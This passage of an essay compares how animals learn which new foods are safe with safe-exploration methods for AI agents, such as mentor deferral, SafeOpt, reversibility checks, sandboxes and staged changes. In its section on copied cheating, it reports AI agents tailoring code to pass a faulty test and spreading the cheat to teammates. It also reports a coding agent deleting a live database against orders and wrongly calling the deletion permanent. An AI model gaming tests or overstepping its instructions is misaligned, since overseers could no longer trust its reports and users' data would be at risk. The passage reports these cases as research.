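Noble and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated evolution. Up to 500 rats foraged from 25 nests, and one in ten food types was toxic. A new type replaced an old one every 16 days, so the rats kept meeting unfamiliar foods. Each rat inherited four genes that set how readily it ate new food, whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath, how many nest-mates it smelled, and whether it considered their health. Rats with the health-checking gene learned to avoid any new food they smelled on a sick companion, while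 rats without it learned to prefer the food regardless of the companion's health.

The researchers varied the chance that a toxic food would kill, and let each population evolve for more than 80 generations. Three strategies emerged:

- When toxic foods killed less than about 30 percent of the rats that ate them, rats tried almost everything and ignored each other's breath.
- At around 40 percent, they smelled each other's breath and checked for sickness.
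- Above about 55 percent, they rarely tried anything new and copied their companions without checking for sickness, as real rats do.

Noble and colleagues then investigated why checking disappeared. When they added enough sick rats to keep the number at 3.3 in every 1,000, checking survived even where toxic foods always killed. This suggests that checking had disappeared mainly because sick rats had become too rare to be worth looking for. Mistakes also contributed. Simulated rats misjudged a companion's health 5 percent of the time, so a rat that checked 1,000 companions would judge about 50 healthy ones to be sick and correctly identify only three sick ones. Many of those errors would do no harm because the rat would already know the food, but each of the others would make it reject a good food.

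The explanation depends heavily on poison acting fast. When the researchers let fatally poisoned rats return to the nest and look sick before dying, checking evolved at every high level of lethality they tested. The researchers concede that their explanation fails if natural toxins kill wild rats that slowly, and nobody seems to know whether they do. The penalties they assigned to smelling and checking were also guesses, and without those penalties checking evolved over a much wider range of conditions.

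Makers of rat poison exploit this weakness by using poisons that kill slowly, which gives a poisoned rat time to pass on a preference for the bait to other rats. The study of nose cells found that the social smells promote a preference for food laced with warfarin, a common rat poison.

### Animals that learn what to avoid

Some animals do learn to avoid foods that others have reacted badly to. Noble and colleagues cite experiments in which red-winged blackbirds avoided an unpalatable food after watching one other bird react to it once. Day-old chicks have a similar ability. The simulation suggests that such species evolved among milder toxins than rats did, but nobody has measured this.

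In 2018 Rose Thorogood, Hanna Kokko and Johanna Mappes showed great tits a video of another great tit biting into a bitter almond, then shaking its head and wiping its beak. When the viewers then searched for almonds in paper packets, they ate fewer bitter ones than birds that had not seen the video. A great tit learning alone needs to taste about eight bad prey. If each one had a one in ten chance of killing it, the bird would have a 43 percent chance of surviving the lesson. If watching another bird halved the number it needed to taste, that chance would rise to 66 percent.

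Prey also benefit when predators watch each other's disgust. In the mathematical model that accompanied the experiment, a new species with warning colours spread more easily when predators learned from each other, because fewer of its members died before predators learned to avoid them.

In a 2013 study in South Africa, Erica van de Waal and colleagues gave each group of wild vervet monkeys two trays of maize, one dyed pink and the other blue, and made one colour taste bitter. The monkeys soon ate only the other colour. Several months later the researchers offered both colours again, neither of them bitter this time. The groups now included 27 infants that had never tasted the bitter maize, and every one ate the same colour as its mother.

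Nobody saw the infants' mothers react to a bad taste during the test, so the infants may have learned only what to eat, as rats do. More surprisingly, nine of the ten adult males that moved into a group preferring the opposite colour switched to the local choice, even though they had learned from experience that it was bitter. This is sensible if the residents know their area better than a newcomer does, but it also shows that an animal may disregard a correct lesson about danger because its neighbours behave differently.

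Copying can also make a wide diet possible. Adult orangutans in Sumatra eat roughly 250 foods. Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues (2025) used long-term observations of wild apes to build a computer model of a young orangutan's development. They could then remove social learning, which no one could do in the forest. Simulated young reliably reached an adult diet by the age at which real orangutans leave their mothers only if they had several ways of learning from others, such as watching closely while another ape ate. The result depends on how often the simulated apes were set to try foods unprompted. The study measured how many foods they learned to eat and did not measure how many poisonings they avoided.

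Having companions nearby may make animals bolder even when they don't copy them. Some wary species explore new things more when companions are present, although ManyBirds did not find that companions made birds bolder.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

An artificial agent can consult a mentor, a person or system whose choices it can observe or ask for. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee as an alternative to agents that must try everything. Mentee never explores by itself. To learn, it gives the mentor control and observes what the mentor does and what happens next. Otherwise, it takes whichever action looks best given its beliefs.

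The difficult part of the design was deciding when to hand over control. Mentee works it out as follows:

1. It assigns a probability to each possible world and to each way the mentor might behave.
2. It imagines the mentor in control for one step, for two steps, and so on. For each length, it calculates the expected information gain, which measures how far its probabilities are likely to shift.
3. It converts each gain into a chance of deferring. Larger gains add more, and longer periods count for less.
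4. It includes gains that it calculated a few steps earlier. Once a long period of mentoring looks worthwhile, Mentee therefore stays likely to defer until the period is over.

In the researchers' own test, the chance of deferring rose by 5 percentage points when a single step had an expected gain of one bit of information, about as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expected gain of 10 bits or more raised it by 50 points, the maximum for a single step.

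Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, but Mentee's designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. Mentee's initial set of possibilities must also include the real world and how the mentor really behaves.

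The condition "from the same position" is a serious weakness in the guarantee, because a trapped Mentee still satisfies it. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the Mentee's exploration is safe. An agent that generalises badly could still destroy itself during ordinary work.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored better on average than the mentor and better than three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of its steps. Assuming that the mentor knows every trap is generous, though, because real mentors will miss some.

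Cohen and colleagues prefer demonstrations to a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions. They argue that a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous course of action simply because it is unfamiliar, but fail to recognise the danger when somebody proposes it. For example, the owner of the server might never think of typing the clean-up command, but if the agent asked for permission to run it, the owner might glance at the help page and approve.

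### An adviser who never enters a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a stronger guarantee for a much simpler world. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. The world must have a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must begin with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser, one of which is true.

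The adviser has to be what Kosoy calls sane. In every state, a sane adviser never takes an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and it has at least some small fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. A sane adviser can still perform very poorly. In a world without such traps, an adviser that acts at random is sane, but an agent that always delegated to it would perform badly.

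The agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on its list implies that the adviser would never take that action in that state. If none does, the action must be safe, because a sane adviser sometimes takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the adviser choose and learns from the choice. It also drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable, so there is a small chance that it will drop the true one and lose its protection.

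If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's limit on the typical number of delegations rises only tenfold, and the limit on its average loss compared with the best policy falls to a tenth. But with 100 times as many hypotheses, both limits rise at least a thousandfold. An agent that has to consider everything that might be wrong with a server would have far too many hypotheses for the guarantee to be useful.

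### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

A real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it can't wait until it has watched the mentor in each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, which they call local generalisation, using the mentor's answer from one situation in another increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two.

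In this method, an ordinary learning algorithm first proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the learning algorithm.

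The researchers prove that as the run gets longer, the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help approaches zero. So does the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run and the agent's. The second result is unusually strong because it limits the total risk, not just the average risk per decision.

The proof requires the mentor's behaviour to be regular enough for an algorithm to learn it from examples. Otherwise, Plaut and colleagues show, an agent that asks for help less and less often can be almost certain to fail even though its mentor never does. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It faces 30,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one risky one, and knowing the safe action for one kind doesn't help with the others. The agent has to guess for at least 29,000 kinds, and about half its guesses are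 wrong. If each decision based on a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, the agent has about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They proved that an agent of this kind eventually earns nearly as much reward per step as its mentor, even in a world with traps. They compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap can't meet the standard just by doing its best from there. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to nearly match it, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible result with a safe but mediocre adviser.

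The agent may have to ask very often. The limit on the number of questions in *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, these are the shares for a million decisions:

| Features describing a situation | Share of a million decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
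| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten features, the share would not fall to 1 percent until the agent had made about 10<sup>44</sup> decisions. Plaut and colleagues say the method is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent past examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. If a server agent's description of a situation leaves out whether the database program has crashed, the agent cannot tell when to ask. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open research problem.

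Even perfect detection can't make up for a bad mentor. If the owner would have run the command that destroys the records, an agent that matches the owner will run it too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Bad habits that animals copy

Animals also copy each other's mistakes. In 1998 Kevin Laland and Kerry Williams trained guppies to swim to food by a long route, although a shorter one was available. They gradually replaced the trained fish with untrained ones. After all the trained fish had gone, the shoal still used the long route. Guppies that had joined such a shoal learned the short route more slowly than guppies that swam alone.

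Copying others can also remove a protection. Horn (1996) cites experiments by Galef in which a rat that had learned to avoid a food after falling ill could lose that aversion after meeting a companion that had eaten it. Losing the aversion corrects a mistake if something else caused the illness, but it leaves the rat at risk if the food was poisonous, and the rat cannot tell which is true.

Rats can correct some bad food preferences copied from other rats by eating the foods themselves. Galef and Whiskin (2001), in *Interaction of social and individual learning in food preferences of Norway rats*, found that a copied preference faded as rats experienced the foods' effects. This helps when a copied food is merely worse than the alternatives, but not when it kills at the first meal.

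### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

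Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when working alone. Vaid then gave the agents a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled each entry as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

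Among other models, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in the older gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So copying an accepted cheat is not inevitable, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model on one type of task.

Many agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had failed, much as Galef's rats copied a sick companion. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated. However, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

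Two explanations fit these results, and both are probably partly right. One is that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The other is that any cheat shows the agent how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which would explain why even a rejected cheat remains tempting.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, except for those next to the planted cheater.

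The habit of cheating lasted mainly within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent if it had not. Restarting an agent may therefore remove much of the habit, as long as the bad example isn't still in the record it reads.

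Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat before the cheat was accepted into the record, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after acceptance. In another experiment with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

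No agent in these experiments could do irreversible harm, but the same copying would be dangerous on a real server. Poison kills most of the rats that eat it, so few survive to lead others to it. A software agent that has deleted a company's customer records keeps running, and its log may read "disk space freed, website restored" for a week before anyone notices the data is missing. Any agent that reads the log that week will find what looks like a successful fix by an agent that still seems to work properly. Vaid proposes that a system should accept code only after it has passed hidden tests. The equivalent for the server would be to record the command as a success only after someone has checked that the customer records are still there.

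## Taking a small first sample

A rat with no companion to copy can still learn about an unfamiliar berry by eating a little of it. If a full meal would have killed the rat but a mouthful only makes it ill, the rat survives and learns that the berry is dangerous.

### What rats do with several new foods

In 1971 Rozin and a colleague, James Kalat, proposed that rats learn which foods make them ill by tending to eat one food per meal, with long gaps between meals that leave time for any illness to appear. Later writers repeated the proposal as fact. The habit would be sensible, because a rat that falls ill after eating four new foods together can't tell which one to avoid.

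*Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods* (Beck, Hitchcock and Galef, 1988) found very little evidence that rats try new foods one at a time. Writers usually cited a 1969 experiment in which Rozin gave three unfamiliar foods to ten laboratory rats short of thiamine. Over several days, four of the rats sampled the foods and ended up eating only the one rich in thiamine. But many of the rats ate two or three of the new foods within the first half hour, and Rozin had not claimed otherwise. When Barnett offered four new foods to wild-type rats in the 1950s, they usually ate all four in the first feeding period, and one rat ate sugar while still holding a piece of liver.

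Beck and colleagues then ran their own test on 24 young rats whose parents had come from a barn. Each rat lived alone for two days with one cup of ordinary chow before the researchers opened three more cups. The new cups held the same chow for half the rats and foods flavoured with cinnamon, cocoa and marjoram for the others. Light sensors recorded when a rat had its head in a cup.

Both groups first visited the new cups at about the same time, but the rats with new foods ate from them more slowly. Three of those twelve rats never ate from the new cups in the remaining two days, compared with one of the twelve that had only chow. The rats were wary of the new foods, but they did not keep to one per meal, and they waited no longer than the chow-only group before starting on the next cup. About 70 percent of them ate a second new food for 20 seconds within half an hour of eating the first for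 that long.

One weakness of the test is that all three new foods had the same base of milk protein, starch and oil, which wild rats prefer to chow by three or four to one. The rats therefore had a strong reason to keep eating, and they may have treated the three as versions of one food. That objection doesn't apply to Barnett's rats, whose flour, wheat, sugar and liver had little in common. Overall, the evidence is against the claim that rats try one new food at a time and wait.

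Wild black rats, a related species, also mix their foods. *Foraging Behavior of a Vertebrate Omnivore (Rattus Rattus)* describes the contents of 165 stomachs. One food usually dominated the meal, but nearly every stomach also held a trace of something else. On average, a stomach held 2.7 foods that each made up less than 1 percent of its contents. Many traces came from large items such as fruits and leaves, so the rats could have eaten more but didn't.

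Trying several foods at once may even be efficient. Suppose one new food in ten is toxic and a rat has three to test. If it tastes all three together, it has a 73 percent chance of staying well and can then accept them all after a single wait. If it falls ill, it has to test them separately, which takes three more waits. On average it needs about 1.8 waits, compared with three if it always tests one at a time. But a rat that falls ill the first time will fall ill again when it retests the toxic food. Beck and colleagues similarly suggest that where toxic foods are rare, rats might do well to taste several in quick succession and separate them only after an illness.

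### Goats that ate too much, and goats that ate too little to learn

Plant-eating mammals can't avoid toxins altogether, because most of the plants available to them contain some. Freeland and Janzen (1974), in *Strategies in Herbivory by Mammals*, argued that these mammals can neutralise only a limited amount of each toxin, and probably can't predict a new plant's effects from its smell or taste. They should therefore eat a variety of plants, take little of a new one at first, and keep sampling, because the same plant may become more toxic as it grows, or even from one hour to the next.

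Goats don't always keep their first sample of a new food small. *Conditioned Flavor Aversion* (Provenza, Burritt and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment with blackbrush, a desert shrub of the southwestern United States. Its young twigs are more nutritious than its old ones but contain far more condensed tannins, which make goats ill. The researchers gave 11 goats that had never seen the shrub five days to get used to the old twigs, then offered them both kinds. After a brief taste, all the goats fed on the young twigs for four or five hours, eating an average of 271 grams each that day. By the fifth day, they were eating 125 grams of young twigs and 590 grams of old ones.

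In another experiment, goats showed no caution on the first day with pellets coated in purified tannins. Goats clearly began with a small amount only in a third experiment, with alfalfa pellets containing lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Provenza and colleagues suggest that the goats given tannin pellets were less careful because their poor diet of blackbrush left them hungry. Hunger doesn't explain the first experiment, in which the goats had enough to eat.

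A sample can also be too small. *How Goats Learn to Distinguish Between Novel Foods* (Provenza et al., 1994) found that goats offered harmful young twigs and harmless old ones learned to avoid the young twigs only after eating enough of them in one meal, about 44 grams on average, and more of them than of the old twigs. The researchers then varied how much of each kind the goats ate and put lithium chloride, which causes nausea, directly into their stomachs. The goats later ate less of whichever twigs they had eaten most of, even if those were the old ones. So a goat that takes a few grams of something new during a large meal may learn nothing about it, or blame the wrong food.

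An animal that has eaten enough of a food to feel an effect can use that effect to limit how much it eats. Du Toit, Provenza and Nastis (1991), in *Conditioned Taste Aversions*, gave sheep and goats food containing 2 percent lithium chloride. After the third day, the sheep's daily intake varied around 39 milligrams of lithium chloride per kilogram of body weight, and the goats' around 27. At the sheep's rate, a 60-kilogram animal would eat about 117 grams of the food a day. A dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram gave sheep a strong aversion, so these animals stopped at a level that probably caused mild discomfort, well short of serious illness.

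### Birds that taste an insect and let it go

A bird can sample an insect faster than a goat can sample a twig, because many insects' defensive chemicals taste bad. The bird seizes the insect, tastes it and decides whether to swallow. In laboratory tests, great tits released unharmed about half of the leaf beetles they attacked.

Earlier experiments had not clearly shown that birds rejected prey because of its taste, since other differences between the prey could have guided them. Skelhorn and Rowe (2006), in *Avian predators taste-reject aposematic prey on the basis of their chemical defence*, removed those differences. They found that birds could reject prey by taste alone, and that their decisions depended on how much of the defensive chemical each prey item contained. Skelhorn and Rowe (2005) had found that domestic chicks tasted and rejected a larger share of prey with a rare defensive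 chemical than of prey with a common one. This looks like a fear of new tastes that takes effect after the bird has attacked.

Tasting takes time, so a bird should do it carefully only when the prey's appearance leaves it in doubt. Some harmless insects mimic the colours of toxic ones. If nearly all the insects with a certain pattern are harmless, or nearly all are toxic, the bird can mostly judge them by the pattern. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* reports that birds rejected the most prey after tasting when mimics made up 40 or 60 percent of the population, and the fewest when mimics were rare or very common. The total number of prey the birds attacked did not explain this difference.

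Birds also eat prey they know is toxic. Barnett, Skelhorn and colleagues (2012), in *Educated predators make strategic decisions to eat defended prey*, trained six starlings with mealworms containing water, a weak quinine solution or one three times as strong, each marked by its own colour. In the last three days of training, the birds ate about 15 of the 18 harmless mealworms, 8 of the 18 mild ones and 3 of the 18 stronger ones. The researchers then fed the birds less. As the starlings lost weight, they ate more of both toxic kinds, until each bird ate everything offered. By then, they had lost at most about 8 percent of their normal weight.

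Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe (2016), in *Learning about aposematic prey*, conclude from such experiments that predators learn how toxic and how nutritious a prey is, and then decide when the nutrition justifies eating the toxin. An animal can therefore learn from sampling how much of something it can tolerate, as well as whether to avoid it.

A rat learns from a trial meal what the food does to its body, but it has to wait for the effects. A bird's taste test takes seconds but only detects flavour, and many poisons have no flavour that would warn the bird.

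### How much a taste improves the odds

By the one-trial rule, a rat that eats a full meal at once for a gain of 10 percent should accept at most about a 9 percent chance that the food will kill it.

Now suppose the rat tastes the food first. If the food is toxic, the taste kills the rat 1 percent of the time. Of the rats that survive the taste, 95 percent recognise the danger and never eat the food again. The rest notice nothing and go on to a fatal meal. The new limit follows in a few steps:

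1. A rat that tastes a toxic food dies from the taste with probability 0.01.
2. It survives the taste but misses the warning with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Its total chance of dying is therefore 0.0595.
3. With probability 0.9405, it survives and returns to its old diet, so its future is worth 1, as before.
4. If the food is harmless, the rat adopts it and its future is worth 1.1.
5. If *p* is the chance that the food is toxic, tasting is worthwhile on average when 1.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.9405 × *p* > 1.
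6. This simplifies to *p* < 0.1/0.1595, or about 63 percent.

In general, the limit is *g*/(*g* + *D*), where *g* is the gain and *D* is the total chance that a toxic food kills the rat. The detection rate has a large effect on it:

| Survivors of the taste that recognise the danger | Chance that a toxic food kills the rat | Highest acceptable chance that the food is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9% |
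| 50% | 50.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 32% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 48% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 63% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 83% |
| All | 1.0% | 91% |

A rat that misses half the warnings gains little by tasting. Most of the benefit comes from the last improvements in detection. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit by 35 percentage points, more than going from 0 to 80 percent does.

The limit also depends on how dangerous the taste itself is. If a taste killed half the rats that took it, the limit would fall to 16 percent even with 95 percent detection. False alarms lower the limit less. If the rat wrongly rejected half of all harmless foods, perhaps because something else had made it ill, the average gain would halve to 5 percent and the limit would fall from 63 to 46 percent.

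These limits show when a single trial is worth the risk on average. A rat that regularly tasted foods with a 63 percent chance of being toxic would have a 3.7 percent chance of dying each time, and after 20 such foods it would more likely be dead than alive. Tasting protects a rat much better where only one food in ten is toxic. After 20 new foods, a rat that tasted each one first would have an 89 percent chance of surviving, compared with 12 percent for a rat that ate a full meal of each.

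### When a small sample gives a useful warning

In this example, tasting a little first protects the rat only if the poison does more harm at higher doses, has effects the rat can notice below the fatal dose, and produces them before the rat takes its next bite.

The gap between the dose that makes an animal ill and the dose that kills it determines how fast the animal can safely increase its portions. Suppose a rat doubles its portion each time it stays well, and its body clears each portion before the next. If illness begins at a tenth of the fatal dose, the rat will always fall ill before it eats a fatal portion, provided its first portion was small enough. If illness begins at 60 percent of the fatal dose, the rat could eat 55 percent of the fatal dose, stay well, double its portion and die. Doubling is safe only if illness begins at half the fatal dose or less.

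Delayed effects also reduce the safety margin that a small first sample provides. If a rat doubles its portion at each meal and feels the effects of a portion only three meals later, it will by then be eating eight times as much.

*Mechanisms of learning in diet selection with reference to phytotoxicosis in herbivores* (Provenza, Pfister and Cheney, 1992) describes cases in which a small first sample does not protect livestock. Cyanide and strychnine act on the nervous system and metabolism without causing nausea, so an animal that survives them does not learn to avoid the food. Small amounts of one species of larkspur improve a cow's digestion, but its poisonous alkaloids take two to four days to reach their full effect. Cattle usually eat more and more of it for several days, then suddenly stop.

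Provenza and colleagues also cite a report that 90 percent of inexperienced goats died within two weeks of entering pastures with white snakeroot, although the survivors learned to avoid the plant. Ranchers in South Africa deal with another poisonous plant, *Homeria pallida*, by putting a non-lethal preparation of it into their cattle's stomachs. The ranchers choose the dose, so the cattle don't have to find a safe one.

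### SafeOpt: widening a set of safe settings

An artificial agent can use the same approach when it adjusts something gradually. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for a machine's best setting without knowingly trying one that might perform below a chosen minimum. *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) describes how the algorithm works and compares it with human behaviour.

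SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It also needs a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For every untried setting, the model predicts a result and a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the settings already tried. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. For each setting, it calculates a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. In the version that Schulz and colleagues used, these lie three standard deviations below and above the prediction.
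2. It puts a setting in the safe set if even the pessimistic result is above the minimum.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for maximisers, settings whose optimistic result is at least as good as the best pessimistic result anywhere. Any of these might turn out to be the best.
4. It also looks for expanders, safe settings where a good result would allow it to add new settings to the safe set.
5. It tries the maximiser or expander it is most uncertain about, and updates the model.

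Schulz and colleagues write that the last step considers only settings that are both maximisers and expanders, but the original algorithm considers settings that are either.

Suppose the server agent is adjusting how many requests the server handles at once, and a speed score must stay above 50. It knows that 100 requests gives a score of 70. For 120 requests, the model predicts 74 with a standard deviation of 6, so the pessimistic result is 56 and the setting is safe to try. For 150 requests, it predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 12. The average is higher, but the pessimistic result is 44, so the agent doesn't try it. If the agent tries 120 and the score is 75, the model might now predict 81 for 150 requests with a standard deviation of 9. The pessimistic result rises to 54, so the agent can try 150.

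A rat that gradually increases its portions does something similar. It starts from a known safe setting, eating none of the food, and each harmless portion makes a slightly larger one look safe.

SafeOpt assumes that harm changes gradually and can be measured immediately. If the server works well at up to 149 requests but crashes permanently at 150, tests at lower settings may not reveal the danger. The algorithm's safety guarantee holds only if the designer correctly assumes how sharply results can change between neighbouring settings. If this assumption, which is an exploration prior, is wrong, the algorithm may try a fatal setting.

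### How people search when a bad result ends the game

Schulz and colleagues tested whether people explore this way. In their first experiment, 61 people chose among 21 settings on a line, ten times in each round, and collected the points each setting produced. They started with one safe setting. The round ended if a result fell below a red line, which made about half the settings unsafe.

The participants scored higher and lasted longer in each round than they would have by choosing at random. Their odds of choosing a setting were about 4.8 times as high if it was in SafeOpt's safe set, and about 5.6 times as high if it was a maximiser. The odds were only 1.1 times as high if it was an expander, which was not a statistically significant effect.

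In the second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 441 settings. In half of the rounds, a result below 50 ended the round. In those rounds, being safe multiplied a setting's odds of being chosen by about 8, while being a maximiser raised them by about a quarter. Again, people showed no tendency to choose expanders, and they stayed close to where they started. This caution did not help them last longer than random choices would have. They also avoided results below 50 in the rounds that had no penalty for them, perhaps out of habit from the other rounds.

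The participants ignored the part of SafeOpt that widens the safe set, so Schulz and colleagues are only half right to conclude that the algorithm describes people's behaviour well. People seemed to use a simpler rule of making sure that a setting was safe and then, in the easier task, picking the best of the safe ones. With at most ten choices in a round, they had little time to benefit from new settings, so the rule may have suited the game. An agent that followed it for years would stay near its starting point and miss anything better further away.

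### Estimating whether an action can be undone

Taking a small dose is one way to limit the harm from a mistake. Another is to try only actions that the agent can undo, however large, but then the agent needs to know in advance which ones it can undo.

One method is to train the agent to return to where it started. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave a simulated robot two policies, one for doing its task and one for getting back to its starting position. The second policy also learned to predict the robot's chance of getting back. When that estimate fell too low, the robot stopped the task and went back while it still could. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used a related idea in the safety policy for their simulated cart and drone.

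In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues found a way to learn from recordings alone whether an action can be reversed. They trained a program to look at two moments from an agent's experience and predict which came first. The program can tell that a whole vase came before a broken one, because broken vases don't mend themselves, but it can only guess whether an open door came before a closed one. If an action leads to a moment that always comes later, the action is probably irreversible, so the agent can refuse to take it.

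Both methods have a problem with rare disasters. A robot has to fail to return many times, at least in simulation, before it can predict such failures well. A program that has never seen a vase break has no examples of breakage to put in order. The second method can also mistake a routine event for an irreversible one. If a server always makes its backup after midnight, the program may learn that the backup comes after the day's work and treat it as irreversible.

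Language models start with some knowledge of which commands are permanent, but they can be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent said the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. An agent that made the opposite mistake, believing it could undo a permanent deletion, would be more likely to go ahead.

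### Trial runs, copies and staged changes

Engineers had ways of sampling a change long before AI agents existed, and an agent can use the same ones.

A trial run, or dry run, makes a program list what it would do without doing it. This helps only if the agent would notice the danger in the list. Without a trial run, the agent should accept at most a 0.1 percent chance that the clean-up command will destroy the records. If a trial run would reveal the danger 95 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 2 percent, and at 99.9 percent it rises to 50 percent. But a list of volumes with names like "data_7f3a" might reveal nothing, in which case the limit would stay at 0.1 percent.

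A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system in which the agent can actually run the command. If the copy includes the crashed database, the agent can run the command, restart the website and see that the customer records are gone. The copy has to be properly isolated, because a copied server that still holds working passwords could message real customers or charge their cards. After Lemkin's data loss, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which gives the agent a separate database to make mistakes in.

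In a staged change, the agent alters a small part of the real system first and then waits. This is the closest equivalent to a nibble, and as with a nibble, the wait has to be long enough for any harm to appear. Suppose an agent installs an update on one server, on ten more an hour later, and on a hundred more an hour after that. If the update has a fault that crashes a server after two days, all 111 servers will have it long before the first one fails.

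Undo lets an agent reverse a harmful action after taking it. In 2025 Yinfang Chen and colleagues tested it in Stratus, a team of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services. Stratus must never leave a service worse than it found it, so if a repair makes things worse, it reverses its changes and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents. That comparison covers the whole design, including undo, but the developers also found that the undo rule itself improved the repairs. Undo makes each attempt safer and also lets an agent try more things.

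Undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake before the option to undo it expires. Suppose a company keeps deleted records for a limited time, and each day there is a one in seven chance that someone notices they are missing. Keeping the records for one day gives the company a 14 percent chance of recovering them, a week gives it 66 percent, and 30 days gives it 99 percent.

### Actions that have no small version

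Some actions cannot be divided. An agent either sends an email or doesn't, and nobody can log in with half a password. Some prey kill a predator at the first bite, and some commands can't be undone once they run.

Starting small doesn't limit the harm from an action whose effects can grow without any further action by the agent. If an agent shows a confidential document to one person as a test, that person can send copies to thousands of others. Similarly, if someone releases a few individuals of an invasive species, those few can breed and spread.

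An agent can also take a small sample that isn't representative of the rest. A bite of a berry is informative because the poison is usually spread through the whole fruit, and the next berry on the bush is likely to be similar. A server's volumes aren't uniform in this way. If one of 50 unused volumes holds the customer records and the agent deletes one at random as a test, it has a 98 percent chance of choosing a harmless one and a 2 percent chance of destroying the records with the test itself. After ten safe deletions, the records must still be in one of the remaining 40 volumes.

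Birds face this difficulty when harmless and toxic insects look alike, and they deal with it by tasting each insect. The agent can do the same by reading some of each volume's contents before deleting any volume. If it can't tell what a volume holds, it can copy the volume first so that the deletion is reversible. The copy would have to go to another machine because the server's disk is full. If the agent has no access to one, it should ask the owner before deleting anything.

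## Learning from one bad outcome

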